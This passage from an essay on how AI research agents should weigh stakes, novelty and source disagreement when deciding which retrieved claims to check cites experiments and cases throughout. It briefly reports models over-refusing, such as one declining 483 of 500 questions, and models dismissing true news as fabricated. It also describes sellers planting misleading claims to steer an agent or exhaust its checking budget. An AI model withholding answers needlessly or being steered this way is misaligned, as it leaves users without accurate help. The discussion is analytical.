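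Often the agent doesn't know what the user wants the claim for, so it can average the loss from an error over the likely uses. Suppose one in a hundred people who ask about the dose is a nurse who will give the drug to somebody. If a wrong figure causes a loss of 1,000 in that case and 5 in the others, the average loss is about 15, three times the loss for an ordinary curious user. The agent could also ask what the figure is for, but when a check would try the user's patience less than a question, it should just check. Even a truthful answer covers only the first use, since people forward reports to colleagues with other plans.

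Baumann notes in *What's A(t) Stake?* (2024) that philosophers have used the word "stakes" for decades without examining it much, and distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. The loss defined here comes from acting on a claim. Philosophers have long disputed whether it should also affect what an agent believes or says it knows.

### Inductive risk

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that even a perfectly impartial scientist has to make ethical judgements. His argument concerns what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence.

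1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make ethical judgements.

In Rudner's example, a tester should demand much more confidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

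Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise, arguing that a scientist should only assign a probability to the hypothesis and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey pointed out that the sentence "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. A scientific law will matter to so many different decisions that wrongly accepting it has no single degree of seriousness.

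Rudner had already considered this reply. He wrote that to report a probability of 97% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey's defenders can answer that being 97% confident of something is different from accepting a second hypothesis about one's confidence. That seems right, but an agent also chooses how much evidence to gather before it reports. A probability of 97% after one search might become 99.9% or 40% after another, and whether the second search is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. So even if Jeffrey's view keeps the stakes from affecting what the agent reports, they still affect how much it should check.

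Heather Douglas took the argument further in a 2000 paper. Philosophers had tried to justify hypotheses by reason and evidence alone, as Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. In the 2000 paper, she argued that the evidence itself involves ethical choices, using dioxin studies in which pathologists had to decide whether borderline slides of rat liver showed tumours. An agent faces a similar choice when it has to decide whether an ambiguous drug label supports the dose in its draft.

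### Pragmatic encroachment

In 1992 Keith DeRose introduced a pair of stories about a bank, which Jason Stanley retold in 2005. Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to deposit their pay cheques, but the queues are long. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the first story it doesn't matter when they deposit the money, but in the second a large bill is due and their account is almost empty. Many people feel that Hannah knows the bank will be open the next day in the first story, but not in the second.

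DeRose's explanation was that the word "know" sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others. Stanley concluded that knowledge itself depends partly on what is at stake for the person, as did Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. One argument for it has these steps.

1. A person may rely on a claim in deciding what to do if, and only if, she knows it.
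2. Hannah may rely on the bank being open when little depends on it, but not when a lot does.
3. So she knows it when little depends on it, and doesn't know it when a lot does.
4. The two stories differ only in the stakes.
5. So what a person knows depends partly on the stakes.

The obvious objection is that an unpaid bill doesn't make the bank any less likely to open. Those who resist the conclusion can say that stakes affect what a person should do, and that Hannah may know the bank will be open and still be wise to join the queue. This means rejecting the argument's first step, that whatever a person knows is well enough supported to serve as a reason for acting. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, examines a subtler reply, on which this step is true but high stakes can defeat the reason without removing the knowledge.

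These views lead to different reports. Suppose the agent has found a dose of 5 milligrams on one decent page.

| View | What rises with the stakes | What the agent should report |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive risk | The evidence needed to accept the dose | The dose, if it meets the standard, and what the standard was |
| Probabilities only | Nothing in the report | The probability that the dose is right |
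| Pragmatic encroachment | The evidence needed to know the dose | "It is 5 milligrams" to the student, "I don't know" to the nurse |
| Stakes bear only on action | The evidence needed to act on the dose | The same confidence to both, with advice to the nurse to confirm it first |

Whether or not knowledge depends on the stakes, it is safer for an agent to keep the stakes out of its stated confidence. A student who asks about a drug dose for a quiz may pass the answer on to a nurse, who can't tell that the agent wrote it for a quiz. A bare probability can also mislead, because models' stated confidence is often far from their accuracy. It is more useful to tell both readers, "One pharmacy website gives this dose, and I haven't compared it with the label."

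### How fact-checkers choose

Newsrooms also have more claims than they can check. Schlichtkrull says they triage, and the most harmful claims are among those they check first. Researchers have tried to automate a related judgement, check-worthiness. ClaimBuster, a 2015 system, learned to rank sentences from US presidential debates using people's judgements of whether the public would want to know if each sentence was true. The CheckThat! shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, took up check-worthiness in 2018, and the 2022 edition had separate labels for harmful posts.

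Triage by potential harm is closer to what an agent needs than a ranking by public interest, which suits a newsroom that wants readers. A ranking by public interest would put a politician's boast about new jobs above the flow rate of a pump. Harm is also easier for an agent to judge, because it usually knows its user's task and can work out what a false claim would affect, whereas a newsroom has to guess who might act on a rumour.

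Systems for dangerous fields often treat the whole field as high-stakes without distinguishing between the stakes of individual claims. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, compare each step of a medical diagnosis with clinical guidelines and gather more evidence when the verifier is uncertain, regardless of how bad it would be to miss that diagnosis. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital whose contract allows an automatic checker to flag at most 5% of its assistant's released answers, and a bad guideline citation counts as much toward that limit as a wrong dose.

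Scoring each claim by harm would fix this, but the scores are hard to agree on. Kartáč and colleagues had three veterinary students or practitioners score each of 4,068 claims. Their agreement on harm was 0.467, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.623 on whether the excerpt supported the claim. They all pictured a vet acting on the answer, and agreement would presumably be lower if they also had to guess how the answer would be used.

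### What models do when told the stakes

Few experiments address this, and most of them test answering or acting rather than checking. The closest is *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), in which four models had to decide whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, and could inspect safety evidence first. Tafveez created 900 scenarios by varying the probability of a problem, its severity, the cost of inspecting and the way the evidence was offered, and ran each scenario five times. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

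| Model | Inspected, negligible to high severity | Inspected, 10% to 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |

These models check more carefully when the possible harm sounds worse. They respond much less to probability, which should matter just as much. If every problem caused a failed launch, an inspection would be worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10% and 105 points when it is 70%. If inspecting deducted 30 points, a model trying to maximise its score would skip the inspection in the first case and do it in the second. The penalty for failure was the same at every severity, so the models were reacting to the description of the harm and not to the score. That may be sensible, but it means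 the wording of a scenario can change how much a model checks. The size of the deduction for inspecting also had a large effect. In a separate set of 50 scenarios, every model always inspected when there was no deduction, but when inspecting deducted 60 points, o3 inspected only 18% of the time and Opus 4.8 72%.

Models have mostly not adjusted their behavior when the stakes are stated only as a number. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining (declining to answer), and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models kept answering nearly everything, and their stated confidence hardly moved. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found much the same in eleven frontier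 models, which typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong.

Wang and colleagues then used a formula, rather than the model's own judgment, to decide whether to answer or abstain, based on the model's stated confidence and the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with high penalties, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The formula removed most of the loss, but the score was still below the zero that the model would have received by always abstaining.

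A model that abstains a lot isn't necessarily responding to the stakes. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point instead of raising it. Larger models may do better. Moon cites an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered.

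Results for agents that act are mixed. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) wrote pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature and asked ten models whether to go ahead or consult the user. Raising the stakes lowered the rate at which models went ahead by 0 to 65 percentage points, and making the action irreversible lowered it by 17 to 63 points. The model that agreed most with human judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, didn't change its rate on any of the twelve stakes pairs. Many pairs accidentally differed in other ways too. On the pairs that didn't, raising the stakes changed Claude Opus 4.8's rate by 100 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 12.

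In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents bought either routine supplies such as toner or safety equipment such as fire extinguishers, and their compliance with purchasing rules was about the same for both. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compared high and low stakes across 144 combinations of model, profession and value. Behaviour differed by more than 20 points in 43 of them, and in five of those 43 it was worse when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% appropriate behaviour to 30% in one setting. Models seem to disclose more when the situation looks severe, even when they shouldn't.

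None of these experiments had an agent divide a limited number of checks among retrieved claims with different stakes. For now, telling an agent that errors are serious and hoping it adjusts seems unwise. Three of Pochampally's models made the correct decision at least 97% of the time when a written policy determined it. An organisation can therefore list the uses it considers dangerous and let a program do the arithmetic. But the program needs probabilities that fit the questions at hand. When Moon set an outside threshold using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the threshold did worse at 75% than the simple instruction to answer or abstain.

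### Misjudged stakes

An agent may misjudge the stakes, especially if it relies on alarming words. It might see danger in "permanently delete" when the file is a disposable cache, but miss it in "remove" when the file is somebody's thesis. A rule Pochampally wrote, which mostly looked for alarming words, agreed with the human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but it changed its decision in only 9 of 48 matched pairs.

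Moderate errors in the loss do little damage, though, just as with errors in p. With the earlier check and G still at 10, a claim that has a 1% chance of being false is worth a single check for any loss between about 190 and 4,200. If an agent puts the loss at 900, it could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and one check would still be the right choice. Three or four broad levels of harm are probably enough for most purposes. The errors to worry about are those that put claims with very different stakes, such as one used for a prescription and one used in a quiz, at the same level.

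Deception is harder to deal with. In Schlichtkrull's example of the ticket seller, the promised refund could be in the small print and still determine which ticket the agent buys. The best defence is to judge stakes from the user's task and ignore how the page presents the claim. Before it buys, the agent can ask whether it would choose the same ticket if the refund didn't exist. The seller can't easily influence that answer without changing the offer. A liar could still spread the deception over ten small claims, none of which would change the choice alone, so the agent should also ask the question with all of one seller's claims removed. Liars can also fill a page with frightening claims to use up the agent's checking budget.

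Caution can also cause harm. If the agent leaves a true recall notice out of its memo because it couldn't confirm the notice, the hospital may buy a faulty pump. A voter who is told only to "contact your local office" may not vote. When told to answer or abstain, one of Moon's models declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%, though it had got about a third of them right when it was made to answer.

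This objection is right about withholding, but it is not an argument against checking. In more dangerous situations, dropping a true claim often does more harm, just as using a false one does. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of falsehood and losses of 100 and 10, one check saves 5.55. If both losses are ten times larger, the check saves 64.5, even though the probability of falsehood at which the agent should switch from using the claim to dropping it stays the same. A nurse who needs to know a dose tonight is badly served by either a wrong figure or no figure, so the agent should spend the extra minute finding the label.

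## How the novelty of a claim should change the checking

In the earlier formula, stakes determine L, and novelty affects p, the probability that a claim is false. Novelty doesn't always move p in the same direction. A claim can be new to an agent because the agent has evidence against it, has never come across the subject, or was trained on data that ends before the event. Of these, only evidence against the claim makes it more likely to be false.

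### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose the agent writing the pump memo finds three more claims. A reseller's page lists the pump's maximum flow rate as 12,000 millilitres per hour, ten times the figure on the distributor's data sheet. The maker's website names the engineer who designed the pump. A second news page says that last month's recall covers the "B" version.

The agent has reason to think the flow rate is false. It should reread the page in case it misread the number, then look for the figure in the maker's manual. It knows nothing about the engineer, so it can judge the name only by how often similar websites get such names right. Since hardly anything depends on the name, the agent can use it unchecked. The recall is too recent for the agent to have heard of it, so the agent should ignore its lack of any memory of one. Manufacturers recall medical devices fairly often, so it should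 search the regulator's current notices.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) sorts about ten thousand invented facts into similar categories. Some contradict strong knowledge, some are plausible but false, and some concern events before or after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. The paper assumes that the model has no prior belief to overcome about events after the cutoff.

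General knowledge often still applies to new events. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged false claims about events after its cutoff and named its basis for each verdict. Of the 240 false claims in the final set, it named general knowledge for 122, such as the fact that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips, and reported no reliable basis for 108. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but a recent claim can clearly conflict with things that were true long before the cutoff. The agent therefore needs to consider what evidence it has against a claim and whether that evidence could be out of date.

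### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule determines how much a report should change the probability of a claim. As before, "odds" means the odds that the claim is false.

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is false ÷ chance of the report if it is true)

Suppose a trade-news page is 50 times as likely to print a claim if it is true as if it is false. Its report then divides the odds against the claim by 50, whatever they were before.

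| Claim on the same page | Probability false before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability false after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker has a new sales director | 10% | 1:9 | 1:450 | 0.2% |
| The maker has recalled every pump it ever sold | 98% | 49:1 | 49:50 | 49% |

The page leaves little doubt about the ordinary claim, but the surprising one, the recall, is still about as likely to be false as true. With the check used earlier (L = 100 and G = 10), the agent should keep checking any claim whose probability of being false is between 1.5% and 77%, so it would use the ordinary claim and investigate the recall. A second, independent report of the same strength would lower the probability that the recall is false to about 2%.

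A more surprising claim doesn't always need more checking. If the odds against a claim are ten million to one before the agent reads a report of it and still 200,000 to one afterward, the agent can usually drop the claim, because no practical check would change the decision.

### Extraordinary claims

Carl Sagan's 1980 television series *Cosmos* made the slogan "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous. David Hume gave the best-known version of the argument in 1748, in the chapter on miracles in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*.

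1. A reasonable person believes things in proportion to the evidence.
2. Testimony is evidence because experience shows that witnesses are usually right.
3. A miracle would break a law of nature, so all our experience of that law is evidence against it.
4. Someone who hears of a miracle should therefore compare two unlikely things, that it happened and that the witness is lying or mistaken.
5. Testimony can establish the miracle only if the testimony's being false would be the greater miracle.

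Bayes' rule makes that comparison exact and shows where the slogan goes wrong. Richard Price objected in 1767 that people often rightly believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony, such as a newspaper's report of a lottery result. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and the newspaper misprints one winning number in a thousand. Before the report, any given ticket has a one in ten million chance of having won. If that ticket lost, the paper would report it as the winner only if it made a misprint and the misprint landed on that number, which has a chance of about one in ten billion. After the report, the probability that the number is wrong is therefore only about one in a thousand.

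An agent should consider how likely the source would be to make a particular claim if it were false, as well as how improbable the claim is. Any specific ten-digit serial number in a pump's recall notice is improbable, but no one has much reason to invent that number. A story that the pump has killed a hundred patients would attract readers whether or not it was true, so its appearance on a careless website is much weaker evidence.

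Ordinary evidence can be enough to support a surprising claim if there is enough of it, although the word "extraordinary" can suggest that a special kind is needed. Charles Babbage argued in 1837 that enough independent witnesses, each more truthful than not, can outweigh any fixed improbability. In the example above, two ordinary reports were nearly enough, but it is hard to make sure that reports are independent.

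A more serious difficulty for agents is deciding which claims are extraordinary. Many eighteenth-century scholars dismissed accounts of stones falling from the sky, and opinion turned decisively only after Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated a large fall in Normandy in 1803. Hume discussed an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost. He thought the prince was right to demand strong testimony, but added in a later note that people who had never seen water in a Russian winter could not be sure what it would do there. An agent is in much the same position with events since its training.

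### Expectations that stop at the cutoff

Suppose an agent was certain, when its training data ended two years ago, that a particular person ran a hospital. If 2% of hospital heads leave each month, there is now a 38% chance she has left. If a page reports her departure, and the report multiplies the odds that she has left by 50, as before, the probability that the report is false falls to about 3%. An agent that trusted the page equally but forgot the two years, and so gave her departure a 1% chance, would still think the report 66% likely to be false.

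An agent can also mistake not remembering an event for evidence that it didn't happen. If its training data ends in January, it won't remember a product recall in March whether or not there was one, so the missing memory shouldn't change its estimate of how likely the recall is.

Chatbots have made this mistake. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired asked several chatbots about it and reported the answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Claude also denied it at first, but then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

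Perplexity's answer suggested that the user had seen misinformation. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a company spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computation on it. The flag should have prompted more checking, since one search could settle the claim. When researchers at Columbia's Tow Center put the question to ChatGPT two days later, it searched and answered correctly. The underlying model had probably not changed in two days, so the decision to search likely made the difference.

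A model that treats its expectations as current may reject evidence that contradicts them. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tested Google's Gemini 3 before its release without an internet connection, and it did not accept that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that when he showed it news articles and images from that year, it called them fabricated. It accepted the date once it could search, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

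Models are also unreliable at reporting their own knowledge cutoffs. Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023, but the tests in *LLMLagBench* (2025) put it in late 2024, which matches the developer's statement. Developers' dates aren't exact either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know of events up to a few months after its stated cutoff.

Whoever runs the agent should therefore give it today's date and its approximate training cutoff. The date can help even with facts the agent has already learned. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where four open-weight models gave an outdated answer although a newer one was recoverable from their memory. Putting a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases.

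### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a set of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method of solving 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed positive number c. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on the hypothesis being true.

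A model trained earlier would have had good reasons to expect an error. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon, including a stronger version of this one. Bad proofs are also common in the field, even in journals. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (2025), Allender and Williams rejected a published proof that P does not equal NP because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Fortnow wrote in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), five days before the announcement, that he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise.

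Suppose the agent gives the refutation a one in a thousand chance of being true, then reads about it on a page with the usual factor of 50. The refutation is still about 95% likely to be false. A short search finds much stronger evidence: OpenAI published a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If such a proof is 10,000 times as likely to turn up for a true theorem as for a false one, the probability that the refutation is false drops to 0.2%.

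The search also turns up Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate refutation with its own Lean proof. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. By 28 October, Fortnow had reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that two other researchers had posted simpler proofs. He had not verified the proof himself but considered the hypothesis "toast". Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, mentioned the result in a blog post after hearing about it from students. Reports that only pass on the announcement add little evidence beyond the Lean proofs.

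A computer-checked proof could still prove the wrong statement. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the main theorem is no better than trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So an agent that confirmed the refutation would still have to reject a claim on a page that it will make scheduling software faster. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem.

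The agent's starting estimate was also out of date. On 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, which Fortnow described in *Open No More* (2026). If the agent had known this and started with a 5% chance that the claim was true, instead of one in a thousand, the first page alone would have raised that chance to 72%. When several claims in one field look impossible, the agent should read a recent overview of the field before it checks them one by one.

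### When memory and retrieved text conflict

Experiments on this usually give a model a passage that contradicts the answer it would give from memory. In an early example, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) recorded eight models' own answers, then had ChatGPT write coherent passages supporting different ones. On questions from one trivia set, GPT-4 kept its original answer only 9% of the time when all the passages contradicted it, but 65% of the time when one of two passages agreed with it.

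In older experiments, models more often kept their remembered answers when a text contradicted them, apparently because the researchers had only swapped a name in the text and left the rest inconsistent. Keeping a remembered answer isn't always a fault in these tests, since GPT-4's remembered answers to the trivia questions were right about half the time.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both kinds of error. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and sports records, with and without a document, and altered the documents to varying degrees. The first column of figures below measures deference, where an agent adopts a false retrieved claim on a question it would otherwise answer correctly.

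| Model | Adopted a false document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

Suppose that in 1,000 such conflicts the document is right 900 times and the model's memory 100 times. Counting only true documents rejected and false ones accepted, GPT-4o would make about 98 mistakes and Claude Opus about 69. A program that always copied the document would make 100. In a fairly reliable collection, then, GPT-4o would gain almost nothing by rejecting documents that conflict with its memory, even though it rejected few true ones.

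The models were less likely to adopt larger alterations. In one example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 milligrams, while the reference document gave the correct figure, 30. GPT-4o adopted 30, but it also adopted 45 when Wu and colleagues changed the document, and rejected only 300. An agent that relies on surprise will tend to catch a misplaced decimal point but miss a dose that is 50% too high.

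Newer models also defer to the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it should answer from memory fell from 89% to 34% when the supplied text contained a plausible falsehood. A model's writing also does not reliably show that it doubts what it has read. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn true and false data into prose. An automated judge scored the models' faithfulness to the data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale when the data was false.

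Newer work also finds that models reject true claims, especially when judging whether news is real. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70% on claims dated before 2024 to 49% on more recent ones, though these figures count both rejecting true claims and accepting false ones as errors. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examined 85 cases in which models had judged true entertainment stories to be fake. In 21, the main cause was distrust of the whole genre. Another recurring cause was that romances, injuries and family quarrels are hard to verify.

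Similarly, in *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026), a model without search labelled a genuine construction accident fake because it seemed "highly improbable". Letting a model search didn't fully solve the problem, because it sometimes treated a lack of reports as disproof and stopped searching. A lack of reports is strong evidence against a claim that an asteroid has just hit the moon, since every news organisation would cover it, but weak evidence against a claim about an accident on one building site.

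These newer experiments don't give both error rates for a current agent that can search, so it is hard to say which error is now more common. That probably depends on the task. Models asked to answer from a document tend to accept too much, while models asked whether a story is fake can reject too much. The subject also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. A model's memory is most likely to be out of date on facts that change.

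### Familiar falsehoods

An agent that checks only what surprises it will miss false claims it already believes. In *RealFactBench*, the model Moonshot-V1 accepted a false attribution of a quotation to Winston Churchill, but rejected it when it could search. Llama-3.1-70B accepted a claim that diatomaceous earth, a mineral powder, removes toxins from the body, apparently because many people credit the powder with a different benefit.

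Agreement between a page and the agent's memory is evidence only if the two are independent. If the model learned the Churchill quotation from pages like the one it has just retrieved, the agreement should not change the agent's estimate of whether the quotation is genuine. Repetition can make almost any sentence look familiar, and models are least likely to abandon answers they have probably seen most often. Xie and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, it kept that answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects.

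Claims that used to be true are even harder to notice. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether eight frontier models would discover recent deaths and departures from office. One direct question was whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March 2026, was alive. The indirect version was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a new book. At high reasoning effort, the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in nearly every setup. On the indirect questions, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points with the models' own search tools, and by 40.5 points at low effort.

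The models could find the news but often didn't search for it. When Phukan and colleagues gave them all the same search tool, more than 75% of the failures on deaths in 13 of 15 setups occurred because the model didn't check whether the person was still alive. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these requests. Retrieving an old profile of Hoare would not have helped, because it would have matched the model's memory.

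An agent should therefore check some claims because of their age, even when they look obvious. These include claims about who holds an office, whether a product is still on sale and whether a person is alive. The agent can estimate the risk from how often such facts change, as in the example of the hospital head. Hoare was 92, and a man of that age has very roughly a one in five chance of dying within a year. An agent whose training data is a year old should search for his name before suggesting that anyone write to him.

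## How disagreement and copying among sources should change the checking

Contestedness is how much informed sources disagree about a claim. Like novelty, it affects p in the earlier formula, since a claim that half the experts reject is more likely to be false than one they all accept. It also affects how much a check can settle. The recall notice will probably resolve a disagreement between two pages about which pumps a recall covers, but another article by one specialist probably won't resolve a question that specialists have argued about for ten years.

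One claim in the earlier table has even odds of being false. Using it if it is false incurs a loss of 5, and dropping it if it is true incurs a loss of 10. The check in that table lowers the expected loss from 2.5 to 1.75. Suppose instead that the only available check is to read another article by one of the specialists, and that such articles reject 60% of false claims and 40% of true ones. Following the article's verdict would raise the expected loss to 4, or to 3 without counting the effort of reading it. So before the agent investigates a disagreement further, it should work out what kind of disagreement it is.

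### What a further check can settle

Many apparent disagreements come from sources that address different questions. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had annotators label conflicts in the search results for 458 queries. The results for 297 queries gave differing answers, but in 115 of those cases the answers were compatible. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", pages gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which were dates of different events in the company's history. The short extracts on a results page often left out the context that explained the difference, so Cattan and colleagues gave the annotators longer passages. An agent should likewise open both pages and compare the version, date, place and definition in each. Two flow rates for the pump may belong to versions A and B.

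Other disputes can be settled by finding the right record. For 62 queries, the conflict came from outdated pages. A search for how many countries recognise same-sex marriage returned pages with totals of 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. A page can also be wrong from the start. One gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, which began on 4 April and ended on 30 May. If the stakes justify the effort, the agent should keep checking such a claim until it finds the record, then give the answer without describing the dispute. If it can't get the record, it should report the conflicting versions and name the record that would settle the dispute.

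More evidence can narrow a dispute among experts without ending it. In the pump memo, the maker's study and the nurses' counts differ on which pump sounds fewer alarms. The agent can check whether both teams counted the same kinds of alarm, how many pumps they observed, and whether anyone has published a third study. It should keep searching as long as new pages add data or help explain the difference, and stop when they only cite studies it has already read. Then it should report the disagreement and how strong the evidence is on each side. Cattan and colleagues ask for a neutral summary of the viewpoints in such cases. That suits differences of opinion, but it would mislead the hospital if one side had a large trial and the other had a few anecdotes.

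A search can't settle a dispute about values. For example, a hospital may have to choose between a pump with fewer false alarms and one that misses fewer real emergencies. The agent can check how often each pump makes each kind of error, but the hospital has to decide how many more false alarms it would tolerate to catch one more emergency. Once the agent has checked the facts, it should stop searching and explain the choice that remains.

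A few people can also make a settled claim look disputed. Suppose a rival company pays six bloggers who never tested the pump to cast doubt on its flow rate, and their posts contain no measurements. An agent that counted pages would call the flow rate contested, but whether a claim is contested depends on what informed sources say. Looking up who runs the blogs, as in lateral reading, might take a minute. If the agent finds no evidence behind the posts, it should report the flow rate and mention the posts only if the buyer is likely to have seen them. It should judge by the evidence, not the number of pages on each side, because one nurse who measured the flow rate is better informed than all six bloggers.

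Misinformation may be rare in ordinary searches. Annotators working with Cattan and colleagues found it in the results for only 5 of 458 queries, and the researchers suggest that search engines keep most of it out of the top ten. But they took their queries from existing question collections, so the share could be much higher in searches about products or elections, where some people gain from deceiving others.

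The agent usually can't tell at first what kind of dispute it has found. It can start with the easy steps, comparing versions and dates and looking up publishers, and then search for a record that would settle the matter. If no record could, the dispute is between experts or over values. Cattan and colleagues found that models often respond in the wrong way for the type of conflict, and that telling them to consider the type first helped a lot but left much room for improvement. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each main claim to its evidence and show contradictions to the reader, because these are easy to miss in a fluent report.

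### RAMDocs and debate between agents

One search can produce several kinds of disagreement at once. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built a test for such cases, called RAMDocs, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. It has 500 ambiguous questions, with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two correct answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. For each question, Wang and colleagues added up to two documents with a false answer, such as 1998, and up to two irrelevant ones. A model passes only if it gives all the correct answers and none of the false ones.

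They also proposed a method called MADAM-RAG, which works as follows.

1. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each reader sees the aggregator's text and may keep or change its own answer.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or until no reader changes its answer.

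The table compares this with putting all the documents into one prompt. FaithEval is an older test in which each question has one correct answer and some documents contradict it.

| Model | RAMDocs, one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG | FaithEval, one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 34.4% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.6% | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
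| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 28.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |

Debate helped much more when the question had a single answer. The best score on RAMDocs was only 34%, though the scoring is strict and the models tested are older.

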